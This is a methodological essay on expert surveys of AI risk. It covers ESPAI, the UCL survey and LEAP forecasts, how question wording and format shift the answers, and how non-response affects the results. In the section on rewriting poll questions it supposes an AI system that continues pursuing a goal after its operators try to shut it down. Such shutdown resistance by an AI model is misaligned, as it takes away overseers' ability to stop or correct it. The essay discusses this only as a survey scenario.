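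Estimates of the danger were also more stable than estimates of the timing. The forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years closer between the two surveys, while answers to the two questions without a time limit hardly changed. Their medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, and their means were 15.7% and 20.5%. Only 149 and 162 people answered these questions that year, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

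A broader question went to nearly everyone. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity. The 2,704 answers averaged as follows, as AI Impacts reports:

| Long-run impact of HLMI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (for example, a rapid rise in human flourishing) | 10% | 23% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 29% |
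| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (for example, human extinction) | 5% | 9% |

Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. About one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. Answers to this question had become less pessimistic since 2022, unlike answers to the questions about extinction. The share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%.

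Several other expert surveys, reviewed by Grace and colleagues, produced lower numbers, though they asked about different things. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 2%. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but a person could call even a one-in-a-hundred chance plausible. In a forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, also from 2022, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. That question did not include disempowerment, which may explain part of the gap with ESPAI.

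AI Impacts' announcement of its 2024 survey includes no percentages for extinction or loss of control, so the 2023 figures are still the ones to quote, with the year stated.

People have begun to put the ESPAI question to other groups, whose answers are not evidence of what AI researchers think but could be misquoted that way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an adapted version given to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The wording was slightly different and the audience answered more than two years later, but they had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk.

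### What researchers worry about most

A survey from University College London (UCL) seems at first to contradict all this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers on an online archive. The survey ran in June and July 2024, about eight months after the 2023 ESPAI. It included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team read each answer and assigned it to up to three categories.

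| Category of worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, behind hype, bias and the public's poor understanding of AI. The 3.4% figure is a little too narrow as a measure of worry about dangerous autonomy, since answers about keeping AI under human control might fall under "alignment and control" instead. But the last five rows of the table add up to only 12%, and the true share is lower if some answers fall into more than one of those categories. One respondent in the "malicious use" category explicitly dismissed rogue superintelligence and worried instead about people deploying much less intelligent AI for their own benefit.

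The UCL team drew a strong conclusion from this in an article from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey question can't support a conclusion that strong. A researcher may feel sure that AI will spread misinformation and also think there is a 10% chance that people will eventually lose control of it. She would have answered "misinformation" in the UCL survey and "10%" in ESPAI. Answers from a thousand researchers with her views would produce an existential risk score of zero in the UCL survey and a median of 10% in ESPAI.

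ESPAI itself contains evidence that researchers think this way. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and the manipulation of public opinion had 79%. The two scenarios involving AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh and tenth. In one, a powerful system causes a catastrophe, and in the other, such systems become very powerful and reduce the role of humans in making decisions. So researchers put roughly the same dangers first in both surveys, which look opposed mainly because their best-known numbers come from different questions.

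O'Donovan and colleagues' deeper objection to ESPAI is that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They also note that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the survey. The first point is a good reason to distrust a figure like 19.4%, especially its decimal place. But it doesn't show that researchers consider loss of control negligible, because the UCL question cannot distinguish someone who gives it no chance from someone who gives it one in ten. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation itself says the answers are valuable for what they reveal about current perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power.

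The UCL survey, unlike ESPAI, shows how belief in AGI relates to fear of it. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, though O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI or specify a date. Only 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Among all respondents, 87% said the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and 9% said the risks are greater.

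### Twenty-year impact and dated forecasts of harm

Some surveys use a twenty-year period, but they ask about AI's effects in general. In LEAP's Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next twenty years. Among experts, 57.5% predicted a somewhat or very positive impact, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. On narrower questions, 72.7% of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, and 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. According to O’Donovan and colleagues' summary of Pew's 2025 survey, experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

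While 57.5% of experts gave positive answers, the other 42.5% can't all be counted as expecting danger. They include everyone who predicted a neutral or mixed effect, and those who predicted a bad one may have been thinking of unemployment or loneliness. The positive answers don't rule out danger either, because a technology can be good overall and still be dangerous. Cars, for example, have probably done more good than harm, but they kill people every day.

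*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from LEAP's next wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, compared with 35% for the public. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that it would come by 2035.

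Most experts do expect this event, in the sense of thinking it more likely than not, since a median of 62% means that at least half of them put the probability at 62% or higher. But the threshold for harm is rather low, because one airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and the event doesn't require AI to direct itself or people to lose control of it. Forecasters most often thought the harm would come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted weapons. A badly tested program that shuts down a power grid would count even if engineers switched it off within the hour.

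The same wave also covered a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Panelists gave separate forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by then.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
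|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2050 column is the closest match to the two decades in the claim, since 2050 is 24 years after the survey. If progress between slow and rapid carries a risk between 1% and 5%, an expert with typical answers would put the overall chance in that range too. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. In their written explanations, panelists argued that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some thought a smaller disaster would lead to new rules before anything on this scale could happen.

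These forecasts have dates, which makes them better suited to the claim than the ESPAI extinction questions. However, they are less suited to it in another way, because they don't specify that humans lose control of AI. For example, terrorists could cause the catastrophe that LEAP describes by using an obedient AI system to design a virus.

### Automated AI research and the warnings of 2026

One way fast progress could lead to loss of control is if AI takes over AI research. Field and colleagues held 25 interviews on this subject in August and September 2025. They report that many leading researchers expect AI to change the world more than all previous technological revolutions did. This belief rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. If the loop works, capability could rise faster than people can test and correct the systems,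 and researchers could miss faults they would normally notice because they would be doing less of the work themselves.

Some later warnings come much closer to the wording of the claim. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His statement covers control, severe harm and, loosely, a date. But it is one well-informed person's judgement, and "meaningful risk" may be well below 50%.

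*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted between the two surveys, but the questions are too different to measure by how much. Support for slowing down also depends on views about policy, so it doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks disaster is. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 5% might reasonably favour a pause, and another who puts it at 30% might oppose one because they think it would only help less careful developers.

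### Why timing and danger cannot simply be combined

None of these questions covers every part of the claim.

| Question | Date | AI directs itself | Serious harm | People fail to control it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI: power-seeking systems | 2043 | Partly | No | No |
| ESPAI: inability to control AI | None | Not required | Yes, extreme | Yes |
| ESPAI: extinction within 100 years | 2123 | Not required | Yes, extreme | Not required |
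| LEAP: harm event | 2050 | Not required | Yes | Not required |
| LEAP: catastrophe | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Not required | Yes, extreme | Not required |
| LEAP: impact over twenty years | 2046 | No | No | No |

It is tempting to fill the gaps by taking the date from one question and the danger from another. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance to HLMI by 2043 and a 10% chance to an eventual loss of control. Multiplying them gives 5%, but that is right only if the two events are independent, meaning that the early arrival of HLMI makes loss of control neither more nor less likely. In general, for any two events A and B, the probability of both must satisfy

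max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

With probabilities of 50% and 10%, the chance that both events happen has a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 10%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, HLMI arrives by 2043 in 50, and people eventually lose control in 10. Let x be the number of futures in which both happen.

| Of 100 imaginary futures | Control lost eventually | Control never lost | Total |
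|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI by 2043 | x | 50 − x | 50 |
| HLMI later or never | 10 − x | 40 + x | 50 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

x can be any whole number from 0 to 10, even among researchers who give identical answers to the two survey questions. One who believes in the feedback loop and thinks that only a rushed transition is dangerous would put all ten bad futures in the top row, so x is 10. Another might think that any system built by 2043 will be of a familiar and controllable kind, and that the danger lies in stranger designs that come later, so x is 0.

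Even the correct value of x would not be the probability in the claim. It includes cases in which HLMI arrives by 2043 and people lose control at any later time, even in 2090. It also leaves out cases in which a system short of HLMI escapes control first.

The same limits apply to averages. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the chance of HLMI within twenty years at 34.7% on average. The average estimate for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control was 19.4%. If the two random groups represent the same population, the average chance of both lies between 0 and 19.4%, a range too wide to be of much use.

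At most a quarter of respondents thought it more likely than not that loss of control would ever lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment, so, if their answers were consistent, at most a quarter can have expected that by 2043. The survey sets no such limit for the serious but lesser harms that the claim includes. None of these surveys asked for the probability that, by a stated year, AI acting without human direction will cause serious harm that people cannot stop, so they cannot show how many researchers expect it.

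## How question wording changes the answers

Even in a survey about dangerous autonomy by a stated year, the percentages would depend on how the question was worded. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by asking about the same thing in a different way. Researchers detect it by randomly assigning respondents different wordings. The groups' beliefs then differ only by chance, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording. AI Impacts has included such comparisons in ESPAI since 2016, and they show how large the effects are among AI researchers.

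### Asking for a probability or for a year

In the 2023 ESPAI, half the respondents gave probabilities for set years and the other half gave years for set probabilities. Grace and colleagues call these the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings.

Someone with consistent beliefs should give equivalent answers in either format. If she thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 25 years, she should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is to arrive within 25 years, and "25 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%.

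The answers from the two halves of respondents did not match. In the fixed-years half, the forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. In the fixed-probabilities half, it reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

The fixed-years half of the respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2057, and the other half gave it an even chance by 2040. A report that AI researchers give HLMI at least an even chance by 2043, twenty years after the survey, is therefore true only of the second group. The same would be true of a report that used 2046 as the deadline.

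The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Sarma and colleagues say that framing can shift estimates for a single definition by 10 to 15 years, which is slightly less than the gap here.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, also reports this effect for every forecasting question in the survey and for the pilot studies. The fixed-years format gave later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Because the bias has kept the same direction, comparisons between editions are more reliable than any single date. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years, so researchers' timelines really had shortened.

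Nobody has established why the formats produce different answers. A respondent who sees "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may take the list as a hint about which dates are reasonable and spread her probabilities across it. The difference may also arise because asking for the year in which the chance reaches 90% assumes there is such a year. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never arrive can't honestly answer with a number, so she may give a date she doesn't believe in or write something absurdly large. Some people did write enormous numbers, which may have been attempts to say "never".

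Grace and colleagues gave each person only one format to avoid confusion, so we can't tell how any one researcher would have answered in the other. Forecasts of any uncertain quantity can use either format. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, contrast asking for the probability of each range of values with asking for quantiles, the values that the quantity has a stated chance of falling below. They describe a significant gap in what researchers understand about the two. So there is no good reason yet to call either 2040 or 2057 the researchers' real opinion, and averaging them is a compromise that doesn't correct for the effect of the format.

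### Asking about tasks or occupations

Whether the question asks about HLMI or FAOL matters far more, and only the HLMI date is close to twenty years away. The gap appears in all three survey editions for which AI Impacts has published both dates.

| ESPAI edition | HLMI reaches 50% | FAOL reaches 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

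Between 2016 and 2022 the two forecasts even moved in opposite directions. HLMI came one year closer, while FAOL receded by 28 years.

The forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close if an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, as Adamczewski argues. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they mention several possibilities.

The word "occupation" may produce later dates than the word "task" purely because of framing. "Task" may make respondents think of something short and well defined, such as translating a page, while "occupation" suggests years of responsibility, difficult colleagues and unexpected problems. A respondent who pictures HLMI as a very long list of short jobs could then date it decades too early by her own standards.

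Or respondents may see a real difference between the events. An occupation is arguably more than the sum of its tasks, but that distinction is hard to maintain when the definition says *every* task, since running a hospital ward for a year is also a task. Some may also have taken FAOL to mean that machines have actually replaced the workers. Sarma and colleagues made that mistake in a long report on forecasting, and a researcher spending fifteen minutes on the survey could easily have done the same.

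Another possible explanation is the series of questions asked just before FAOL. Respondents first estimated when four occupations would become automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and estimate when that would happen. A respondent who chose priests and wrote 90 years could hardly then say that all occupations would be automatable in 30. People who received the HLMI question did not have to think of the hardest task first.

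This explanation may be a reason to distrust the HLMI date, although it is usually held against the FAOL date. Both definitions require machines to do everything, so the probability of either can't be higher than the probability of its hardest part. The right way to answer is to think about the hardest part first, and the HLMI respondents may have said 2047 because nobody reminded them to.

Finally, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". FAOL respondents could allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI research, any of which might delay automation.

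A rough calculation suggests that this condition can't explain most of the gap. Straight lines between the published points put HLMI at about 48% by 2046 and FAOL at under 20%. Suppose the two events are really the same, and that a major disruption would rule out automation before 2046 altogether. If d is the probability of no such disruption, then

P(FAOL by 2046) = d × P(HLMI by 2046, given no disruption)

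With 20% on the left and 48% on the right, d is about 42%, so respondents would have to put the chance of a major disruption to science within 23 years at 58% or more. If disruption would only slow automation, that chance would have to be even higher. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert on global risks gave only a 20% chance of a worldwide catastrophe by 2100. A disruption to science could be much milder, such as a long depression, but 58% is still a very pessimistic estimate for a group that mostly thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones.

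An experiment could separate these explanations. A survey team could write eight versions of the question by varying whether it asks about "tasks" or "occupations", whether it follows the preliminary questions, and whether it includes the condition about disruption.

| Explanation | What the experiment would find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The word itself, or a difference that people see between the events | "Occupations" gives later dates even when everything else is the same |
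| The preliminary questions | Adding them moves HLMI decades later, and removing them brings FAOL closer |
| The condition about disruption | Adding it to FAOL brings the date much closer |

In 2023, 2,488 people answered one question or the other, enough for 311 in each of eight versions. To distinguish a quirk of wording from a real difference in meaning, the team could also show the same person both definitions and ask whether one milestone could happen without the other. If most people said no and then changed their dates to match, the original gap would look like a framing effect.

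### Asking for a percentage or for odds

Wording effects can be much larger when the event is rare. The most extreme known example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts on various global risks forecast dangers including nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger and colleagues also surveyed 912 college graduates as a sample of the public.

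The graduates first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the researchers showed people ten examples of probabilities, including these:

- 1 in 2, the chance that a fair coin lands on tails
- 1 in 300,000, the lifetime chance of dying from lightning
- 1 in 10 million, the chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States

They then asked for the chance of each disaster in the form "1 in X", with the respondent filling in X.

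| Median public estimate, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a factor of 600,000 is nearly six of them. The public rates extinction by AI as about as likely as drawing a particular card from a full pack when answering on one scale, and as a hundred times less likely than death by lightning when answering on the other.

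The usual explanation is anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on whatever numbers are at hand. People who see a percentage scale think in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so even a "very small" answer comes out as 1% or 2%. The lightning and presidential examples give people much smaller numbers to start from. Both median answers in the second survey were within a factor of three of the presidential example, which suggests that it influenced them.

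AI's share of the total extinction risk differed much less between the two formats than the estimates themselves did. It was 40% in the percentage answers (2% out of 5%) and 50% in the odds answers (1 in 30 million out of 1 in 15 million). So these respondents may have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost no idea of the absolute size of any of them.

The follow-up changed both the format of the answer and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. In the discussion beneath the institute's announcement, one reader suspected that the examples mattered and proposed swapping them. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Another would answer with "1 in X" after seeing common ones, such as the 1 in 6 chance that a die lands on five. Together with the two original conditions,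 these groups would cover all four combinations. If the examples are responsible, people who saw common events should give high answers even in the "1 in X" format.

Savadori (2025) provides independent evidence that the format itself has some effect. The study compared how people judge the chance of catching a disease when they read it as "1 in 50" and as "20 in 1000", both 2%. People tend to treat the "1 in X" version as the higher risk, and they found it easier to picture and to connect with real examples. If "1 in 1,000" feels larger than it is, a person who wants to express "extremely unlikely" must choose a bigger X. This would push answers in the same direction as the institute's result, but it probably explains no more than a small part of the 600,000-fold difference.

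The tournament didn't test whether experts are equally affected, which matters for claims about people in tech. Its experts and superforecasters answered in percentages, and nobody asked them again with odds. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself in the same discussion, thought the effect was probably weaker among them because most of the experts had considered the subject before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

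Another participant agreed but pointed out that the effect could be much smaller than six orders of magnitude and still reduce the estimates to almost nothing. If it were four orders of magnitude for experts and three for superforecasters, the experts' median of 3% for extinction by AI would become 3 in a million, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 4 in a million. The well-known disagreement between the two groups would almost disappear.

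AI Impacts has given arguments of varying strength against the suggestion that ESPAI respondents who write 5% really mean something tiny. One is that a person who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number should write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This addresses rounding but not anchoring, because an anchored respondent has no number in mind to round until she answers the question.

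The project makes a better argument from the other answers. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that these also stand for tiny probabilities. If only the small answers were mistaken, the true distribution would have many people above 10%, many near zero and hardly anyone in between, which would be odd.

AI Impacts also notes that researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher probabilities than the rest. If the question format had inflated the percentages, people who had thought more about the subject should have noticed and given lower ones. This is good evidence against that explanation, but it isn't decisive, because someone who concludes early that the risk is negligible has little reason to keep thinking about it. AI Impacts adds that the six-order-of-magnitude effect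 has been seen only once, and that nobody knows whether the answers in odds are more reliable than the percentages.

AI researchers' answers seem unlikely to fall by anything like a factor of 600,000, but a factor of ten is quite possible, and that would turn a 5% chance of extinction into 0.5%. This problem affects forecasts for HLMI much less, because a researcher who gives a 30% or 50% chance is using the middle of the scale, where percentages work well.

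The institute has made finding better ways to elicit forecasts of small probabilities a research priority. In *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a discussion of that plan, a reader suggests recalculating the tournament's results with less weight on people who handle small probabilities badly, or without them. The reader also favours comparative judgments, such as whether one event is more or less likely than another. These seem worth trying, since the public compares AI with other dangers fairly consistently.

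### Reporting a forecast of votes as a forecast of events

Wording can also cause problems when someone summarises the answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer treatments. The institute later corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose this scenario, over a slow and a moderate one, as the best match for what has happened.

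The two quantities are equal only in a special case. Let p be the probability that progress really is rapid, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share that would choose it if it isn't. The share that a respondent should expect is

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Three imaginary panelists with very different beliefs can therefore give the same answer.

| Imaginary panelist | Chance of rapid progress (p) | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Expected share |
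|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the panel completely | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Thinks the panel is easily impressed | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Thinks the panel is hard to impress | 50% | 40% | 6% | 23% |

The report's original sentence was true only of the first panelist. The second thinks rapid progress is very unlikely, and the third thinks it is as likely as not.

Even the first panelist's answer depends on how the institute scores it. He thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. If the penalty is the square of the error, as it was in LEAP, his best answer is the average, 23%. If the penalty were the size of the error, his best answer would be 0%, because he thinks there is a 77% chance that it is exactly right. Probably few panelists worked this out. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and some people probably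 wrote down how likely they thought rapid progress was.

Because the question also used the words "best matching", a vote for a scenario means that the panelist thought it was the closest of the three available, not that they expected the events in it to happen. Even the slow scenario included household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Panelists who expected far less progress still had to count their forecast as "slow", and those who expected superintelligence had to count theirs as "rapid".

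The mistake affected one of 18 questions. Murphy and colleagues' main conclusion, that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies, also rests on the other 17. But the affected question came closest to asking how fast AI will advance overall, so it was the one outsiders were most likely to quote.

### Rewriting a vague poll question

Informal polls tend to have simpler faults. An invented but typical example is the question "Will AI become autonomous and dangerous?" with the options "Yes, soon", "Yes, eventually" and "Not for a long time".

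A pollster who wants to know how many people expect dangerous autonomy within twenty years could ask these two questions instead:

1. What is the probability that, before the end of 2046, an AI system will continue to pursue a goal for at least a week after the people who run it have tried to shut it down, choosing its own steps without any person directing it?
2. Suppose that this happens. What is the probability that, before the end of 2046, such a system will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage after the attempts to shut it down have begun?

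The original question combines several events, so someone who expects autonomous but harmless AI has no way to say so. Professional surveys have this fault too. ESPAI's extinction questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents intended for each. The rewritten version first asks about self-direction and loss of control, then asks how likely harm is if those occur. A respondent who answers 30% and 10% gives the whole event a probability of 3%.

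The next fault is **undefined terms**. "Autonomous" could describe a robot vacuum cleaner, and "dangerous" could describe a car. The new questions replace these words with conditions an observer could check. Their threshold for harm comes from LEAP's question about AI-driven disasters. The phrase about choosing its own steps is meant to exclude ordinary computer worms, which can also survive for years after people try to remove them. Other pollsters might prefer a month to a week, or a thousand deaths to fifty, but stating the threshold matters more than which one they choose.

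The original wording also gives no date. "Soon" could mean two years to an engineer and thirty to a historian, but the poll would count their votes together. Putting "before the end of 2046" in both questions keeps the deadline the same no matter when someone quotes the answers.

Finally, there is **no "never" option**. All three choices imply that the event will happen at some point, so people who think it won't must either skip the question or pick "not for a long time". In the new version they can write 0%, and the instructions should explain what that means. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, explains that 0% means the event is certain not to happen and that anything above 50% means it is more likely than not. In the new questions, 0% would mean certain not to happen by the end of 2046. A pollster who would rather ask for a year should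 add a "never" box, because without one some respondents will probably give dates thousands of years away.

Asking for a probability also records how uncertain each respondent is, which a yes-or-no vote does not. Murphy and colleagues found that each expert's own uncertainty accounts for about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts. The pollster can still report the percentage of respondents whose combined probability is above 50%.

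The format of a question affects the answers even when its terms are well defined. A careful pollster would ask half the respondents about a fixed date and the other half for a year, then publish both results. For very small probabilities, the pollster would also let a random half answer in odds.

The easiest precaution is to watch a few people answer the questions before the poll opens. AI Impacts asks test respondents to say aloud what they think each question means as they take its survey. A few such sessions would probably have shown that some LEAP panelists were reading a question about votes as one about progress.

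## Who was asked and who replied

Even a well-worded question measures only the views of the people who answer it. In the 2023 ESPAI, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts managed to contact did not reply. If they think differently about AI from those who replied, the published percentages misrepresent the field's views. This error is called non-response bias, and it doesn't shrink as the number of replies grows.

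### From names to answers

Most of the loss happened at one point, between receiving the invitation and opening the survey, as the counts from Grace and colleagues show.

| Stage | People | Share of names |
|---|---|---|
| Names on papers at six venues | about 21,800 | 100% |
| Team found an e-mail address | 20,066 | 92% |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 85% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 15% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 13% |
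| Finished | 2,650 | 12% |

About 15,200 people with working addresses never opened the survey. Because they can't have been reacting to the questions, any objection they had may have been to the invitation or the people who sent it.

To avoid putting people off, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But the invitation linked to earlier editions of the survey and gave some of the team's names and affiliations, so recipients who remembered the headlines could guess that it would ask about risk. AI Impacts has some evidence that such clues had little effect on whether people replied. In 2022 Katja Grace, who leads the project, varied the logos on the invitations, using those of the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, among others. Between 8% and 9%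 of people replied whichever logos they saw. She was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time, so this was not a careful experiment, but a strong effect would probably have been visible.

AI Impacts also offered payment and sent reminders to get more replies. For the 2023 edition, it put its addresses in random order and offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate over the following days, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. It sent most invitations on October 15 and four reminders before the survey closed on October 24. Reminders seem to make a large difference, since in 2022 they roughly doubled the response rate, to about 17%.

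Payment reduces bias if it brings in people who aren't interested enough in the subject to reply without it. It can also introduce bias by attracting junior researchers more than senior ones. The median respondent needed an estimated 16 minutes, so $50 works out to nearly $190 an hour, which is generous for a doctoral student but may not interest a senior scientist at a large company.

### The worst case

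Of the 661 respondents who received the loss-of-control question, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts picked those 661 at random, so the figure should hold for all 2,778 respondents to within about four percentage points. The figure for everyone contacted depends on how the 15,681 people who gave no answers would have responded.

Let r be the response rate and p the share of respondents who hold some opinion. If none of the non-respondents hold it, the share among everyone contacted is r × p. If all of them do, it is r × p + (1 − r). For the 2023 survey these limits are

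0.15 × 0.51 ≈ 8%  and  0.15 × 0.51 + 0.85 ≈ 93%

The distance between the limits is always 1 − r, here 85 percentage points, so a survey with a hundred times as many invitations and replies would have the same range. Counting the people whose addresses were missing or no longer worked widens the range slightly, to between 6% and 94% of the original names.

Nobody should believe either limit. The lower one requires every single non-respondent to put the risk below 10%, when half of the respondents did not. It is more realistic to suppose that people who give at least 10% are k times as likely to reply as people who give less. The true share is then

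p / (p + k × (1 − p))

| If people who give at least 10% are | Share among everyone contacted |
|---|---|
| half as likely to reply | 68% |
| equally likely to reply | 51% |
| one and a half times as likely to reply | 41% |
| twice as likely to reply | 34% |
| three times as likely to reply | 26% |

A moderate response bias would lower the headline figure but leave it substantial. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, a quarter of the field would still see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The size of the correction depends on which row of the table is closest to the truth.

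### What is known about the people who did not reply

Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not, and looked up public information on their gender, region, citations, the year they started a PhD, and whether they worked in industry.

Respondents and non-respondents differed most in where they worked. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and researchers in Asia at 84%.

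These gaps are sizable, but most of them hardly affect the answers. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, so adding more industry researchers would probably not change that figure. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of both groups. The shortage of researchers in Asia probably makes the published risk figures too low, since respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median of 10% and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

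Non-respondents' opinions are harder to look up than their employment. Working in industry apparently affected the decision to reply by a factor of about 1.6. If opinion had a similarly strong effect, in either direction, the share giving at least 10% would lie between about 39% and 62%. That seems a reasonable working range, though it rests on an analogy rather than a measurement of what non-respondents think.

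AI Impacts accepts that researchers who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, and a few have written in to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But their overrepresentation can't account for much of the result. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and most people who work on AI safety would surely choose that answer. Even if everyone who chose it gave at least 10% on the loss-of-control question, removing them all would only lower the share who gave at least 10% from 51% to (51 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3), or 45%.

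AI Impacts relies most on a different comparison, between the whole sample and respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little." Both had a median answer of 5% on the extinction questions. People who have thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise an alarm.

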